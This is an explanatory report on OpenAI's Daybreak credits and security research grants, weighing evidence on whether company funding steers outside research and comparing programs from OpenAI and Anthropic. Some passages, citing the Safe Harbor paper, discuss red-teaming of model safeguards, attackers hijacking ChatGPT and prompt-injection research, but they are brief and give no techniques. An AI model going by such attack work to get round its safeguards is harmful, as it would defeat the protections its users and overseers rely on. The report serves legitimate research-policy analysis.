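Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* likewise describes it as subsidized access rather than a grant fund, although it reports that OpenAI asks applicants whether they need access, funding or both. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee either one. OpenAI did not say how large the subsidy is, so recipients may have to pay part of the price.

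The six-month deadline is ambitious. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. If the whole sum went on access, each would have to use an average of $500,000 worth before the deadline. Many of them, such as security companies, are not the defenders this offer is for. A small water utility may have nobody free to check what a model finds. OpenAI seems aware of this. It is running a pilot to train defenders and help them confirm and repair flaws, with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how many participants the pilot will have at first.

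Unused access costs OpenAI very little, so the amount used will be more informative than the amount promised. OpenAI has not published the amount used. It has since added another way to access the same models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, would offer up to $25 million in credits to organizations that provide essential services. Eligible Amazon customers get $50,000 each to spend on Daybreak models by March 31, 2027, which is enough for 500 organizations.

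## Do grants from AI companies steer what outside researchers study?

Grants from AI companies probably steer outside research a little, mostly because companies choose which projects to fund rather than because researchers change course for the money. Nobody has measured this for OpenAI's program. The available evidence comes from medicine, citation records and the experience of people who test AI models.

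Agenda steering is a funder's effect on which questions researchers choose. It is different from the "funding effect", in which sponsored studies tend to favor the sponsor. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, a Canadian case study, describes the funding effect as well established across many fields, even among studies with equally good methods. In drug trials, it can arise from the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same one, and so could not have shown that a competitor's drug was better.

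Funders can steer research even when every study is sound. The same article reports what Fabbri and colleagues found among projects sponsored by food companies: 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. The public therefore learns less about the sponsors' products.

OpenAI's terms protect a grantee's findings better than the choice of research question. Grantees keep their intellectual property and OpenAI claims no veto over publication, so grantees can report that a model performs badly. But these rights don't help get a question studied if no funded project covers it.

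At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado described her and her colleagues' review of 36 studies on how sponsors influence research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry favored work on things it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed that companies promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten relied on surveys and interviews.

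The internal documents are the best evidence of intent. Comparing research topics across sponsors can't show whether a company redirected researchers or found people who already shared its interests. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* says surveys are limited because researchers may not notice what influences them. It also cites studies that found no significant skew in academic agendas from commercial ties.

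### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

OpenAI steers research most visibly by publishing topics, as it did with sixteen suggestions in 2023 and five priorities in 2025. On the application form, OpenAI says it is looking for new angles "especially" if they touch on its priorities, but applicants have succeeded without following this preference. Berkeley won its grant for work on prompt injection before OpenAI made the security of AI agents a priority, so grantees may also have influenced OpenAI.

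Public funders also steer research, often deliberately. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* summarizes a review that treats government involvement as a possible threat to research integrity. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes requests for applications on topics it wants studied. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate what it costs to change the direction of a scientist's research.

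Myers compared each request with scientists' earlier work and estimated how likely they were to apply. In simplified form, the model is:

Pr(apply) = α + σS + φP + δN

S is the similarity between the request and the scientist's earlier work, P is the money on offer, and N is the number of competitors the scientist expects. The model includes N because a large sum attracts competitors, and ignoring them would understate the effect of money. If similarity falls by ΔS and competition stays the same, the money has to rise by (σ/φ)ΔS to keep the scientist equally likely to apply.

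Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes Myers's working paper, which found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million per year.

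OpenAI's smallest grant, $10,000, is 1% of that annual sum, so it is very unlikely to redirect a whole laboratory. But the comparison is rough, because biomedical researchers may need new equipment and staff to change topic, while someone who studies language models may need only new software. A small grant can also pay for a side project without changing what the rest of the laboratory studies.

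*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) offers some support for the side-project idea. Myers and Tham asked US professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Those offered smaller grants were slightly more likely to choose projects less related to their current work, while those offered larger grants were slightly more likely to expand existing projects.

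Small awards could also add up if many companies want similar work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) lists programs from Google, Microsoft and Meta alongside OpenAI's. A change of direction can also last. Myers reports in his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), that scientists who won the targeted NIH grants changed direction significantly and that the change persisted.

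### Choosing the winners

A funder with many more applicants than grants can shape a field by choosing whom to fund. OpenAI received over a thousand applications and funded 28. If it favored certain topics, work on them could grow even if no researcher changed what they studied. The Boston University group, for example, may have won its grant because it was already studying how well language models find vulnerabilities.

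Myers and Tham likewise conclude that grant design mainly affects who seeks the money and has little effect on what recipients do with it. In their survey of professors, changing a hypothetical grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the probability of choosing a given research strategy by only 1–2 percentage points. But the professors could spend the money on any project, so the survey doesn't directly test grants with a preferred topic, such as OpenAI's.

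The broadest data on AI research come from Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They and two colleagues studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the papers' acknowledgments to identify funders. The share with industry funding changed as follows:

| Year | Papers with industry funding |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.6% |
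| 2016 | 4% |
| 2020 | 11% |
| 2022 | 9% |

The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. This gap doesn't show that company money made the papers influential, because companies may choose stronger research groups and they also fund widely used software whose papers are often cited. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. The paper equates this with 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives about 2%.

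The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that industry-funded papers disproportionately cite one another. They did so only about 2% more than average on the study's measure, and the tendency was stronger in the other two groups. The figures on subject matter are more relevant to steering. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of citations from industry-funded papers, 75% from papers with other funding and 72% from unfunded papers. If companies were narrowing the subject matter of AI research, the effect was small by this measure.

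All of this data predates OpenAI's program. Acknowledgments also omit some support, particularly credits and access to models, which have since become most of what OpenAI offers defenders. So the small effects are only weak evidence about today's programs.

### Credits, exclusions and permission

API credits probably influence which models researchers study more than which questions they ask. A grantee with only credits can investigate almost any defensive problem as long as the work uses OpenAI's models. Someone studying how attackers hijack ChatGPT needs access to it anyway, so credits just lower the bill. But someone testing whether a defense works across many models has a reason to test OpenAI's first and perhaps stop there.

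Access affected which models researchers tested, even without grants. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that most outside testing of safeguards was done on models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could download Meta's Llama 2 and test it without risking the loss of an account. OpenAI's models were powerful, popular and available through an API.

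OpenAI's ban on offensive projects could also narrow what people study, although the MIT grant shows that the ban wasn't absolute. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar pressure outside grant programs, where researchers unsure how a company will react may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones. Neither OpenAI's 2023 list of suggested projects nor its 2025 list of priorities includes an independent audit of its safeguards. OpenAI does invite some criticism by asking applicants for evidence that models fall short in security work, but a model missing a vulnerability is a different problem from a safeguard failing to stop an attacker.

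Controlling access to stronger models is now probably OpenAI's most powerful way to steer security research. In the Daybreak tests, a model with standard access completed almost none of the advanced requests that the most permissive setup handled. Researchers who need that setup must get OpenAI's approval, whether or not they have a grant. OpenAI has a real safety reason for requiring approval, but the requirement still affects which studies are possible.

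Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its access programs, and that some applicants to companies' programs never heard back. They also report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it isn't enough to tell how common these problems were. They also note that their sample left out people who had decided against doing public-interest research, so it could understate how many were put off.

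"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protections to academic research on model safety, though the paper describes their scope as still somewhat unclear.

### Applicants who lose

A grant program can also influence the applicants it rejects. An applicant may adjust a project to fit the program's priorities, be rejected, and continue with the adjusted project. OpenAI turned down about 35 applications for each one it funded. If one in ten of the rejected applicants had kept a topic chosen to fit OpenAI's priorities, that would be about 97 projects, more than three times the number of grants.

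This is only an illustration, since no data exist on what losing applicants did next. Myers reports that applications to targeted NIH requests were less similar to scientists' earlier work than applications through the NIH's open channel were, which suggests that some scientists move away from their usual work to fit a funder's topic. But the targeted requests offered larger awards and better odds of funding than the open channel. OpenAI's small awards and low acceptance rate give applicants much less reason to change direction, and many probably relabeled work they had already planned.

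### Comparing winners with near misses

Comparing winners with narrowly rejected applicants, as suggested earlier, could also separate how OpenAI chose winners from how the grants affected their research. An analyst would measure how closely each researcher's papers matched OpenAI's priorities in the two years before the application and the two years after the decision. If both groups' papers matched equally well at first and only the winners' papers became a closer match, the grant probably changed what the winners studied. If the match didn't change for either group, OpenAI had mostly funded people already doing the work it wanted.

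The comparison depends on the near misses being similar to the winners. Research on NIH grants can get closer to this because, as Myers explains, NIH reviewers score each application but the NIH funds applications by rank. Two applications with similar scores can therefore have different outcomes because one faced stronger competition. OpenAI reviews applications as they arrive, so a similar comparison would require it to have recorded comparable scores or at least a list of close decisions.

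Even then, with 28 winners and 28 near misses, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect to expect from a $10,000 grant. Failing to detect an effect would therefore reveal little unless several companies pooled their records. The comparison would also miss any shift in research interests that applicants made while writing their proposals, because both groups would have made it. Detecting that shift would require a third group of similar researchers who never applied.

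### How other company programs compare

Some company programs are much more likely to change what researchers study. The amounts below are what the companies offered, which may differ from what they spent.

| Program | Amount | Form | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 | $1 million, in steps of $10,000 | Cash, credits or equivalents | Defensive security only |
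| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million | Grants; student fellowships split between a stipend and research costs | Technical work on making superhuman AI safe |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 each | Credits | OpenAI's public models; credits expire after 12 months |
| OpenAI's 2026 offer to academics | Access for 100,000 researchers | A year of free use | Aimed at science and mathematics; no access to model weights |
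| Anthropic's 2026 offer to defenders | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | Mostly credits | Selected organizations; defensive security |

The Fast Grants were the most direct attempt to bring researchers to a new topic. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, applicants needed no earlier work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and OpenAI was looking for people who wanted to try it for the first time. The largest grant would cover two years of the extra $1 million a year in Myers's estimate. OpenAI ran the program with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's side. If so, OpenAI was helping to decide which research someone else's money would support, as well as its own. OpenAI was steering research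 openly, and anyone who thinks alignment gets too little attention may welcome that.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* covers a wider range of subjects, including fairness, misuse and AI's effects on society, and OpenAI welcomes questions outside its list. The program gives researchers credits that only work on OpenAI's public models, and this may limit them more than the list of topics does. For example, the list includes how models work internally, but using the public models is a poor way to study that. Researchers must also follow OpenAI's usage policies, even for safety research.

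The 2026 offer to academics, worth about $2,400 per place at the list price of $200 a month, has the least to do with choosing topics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* quotes OpenAI as saying its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". But the offer suits people who use AI for science better than people who study AI. Many who study AI want model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and OpenAI is not providing them.

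Anthropic offers defenders up to $25 in credits for every dollar it donates. The credits are for using a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, and go mainly to organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could speed up repairs considerably, but they are more like OpenAI's 2026 credits for security companies than a research grant.

### What to weigh before applying

An independent researcher can judge the risk of steering by first writing down the project they would do without the grant. The risk is small if they only have to describe that project differently to fit OpenAI's priorities. A $10,000 award is rarely large enough to justify changing the research question.

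Allowing for the chance of rejection, an application is worth $1,000 on average if the original $1 million is spread over a thousand applications. That equals 20 hours of work at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. A researcher who needs longer than that to write a proposal is probably better off applying only if the proposal will be useful elsewhere. Someone who needs just a few hundred dollars of model use could try the Researcher Access Program instead.

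Credits suit a project whose main cost is running OpenAI's models, but an applicant whose main cost is paying someone to check the results should ask for a full research grant. Tests on at least one other company's model and one that anyone can download are also worth budgeting for, because they show whether a finding holds beyond OpenAI's models and let other people repeat part of the work if OpenAI withdraws the model used in the original study.

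Anyone who plans to attack a model or its safeguards should first get written permission. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI can change the agreement by posting new terms on its website, but any other amendment needs both sides' signatures, so an employee's informal assurance may offer little protection. Applicants should also find out whether their project needs Daybreak approval and, if so, get it before relying on the credits. Since a suspended account could stop unrelated work, researchers should keep copies of their data and model outputs somewhere OpenAI doesn't control.
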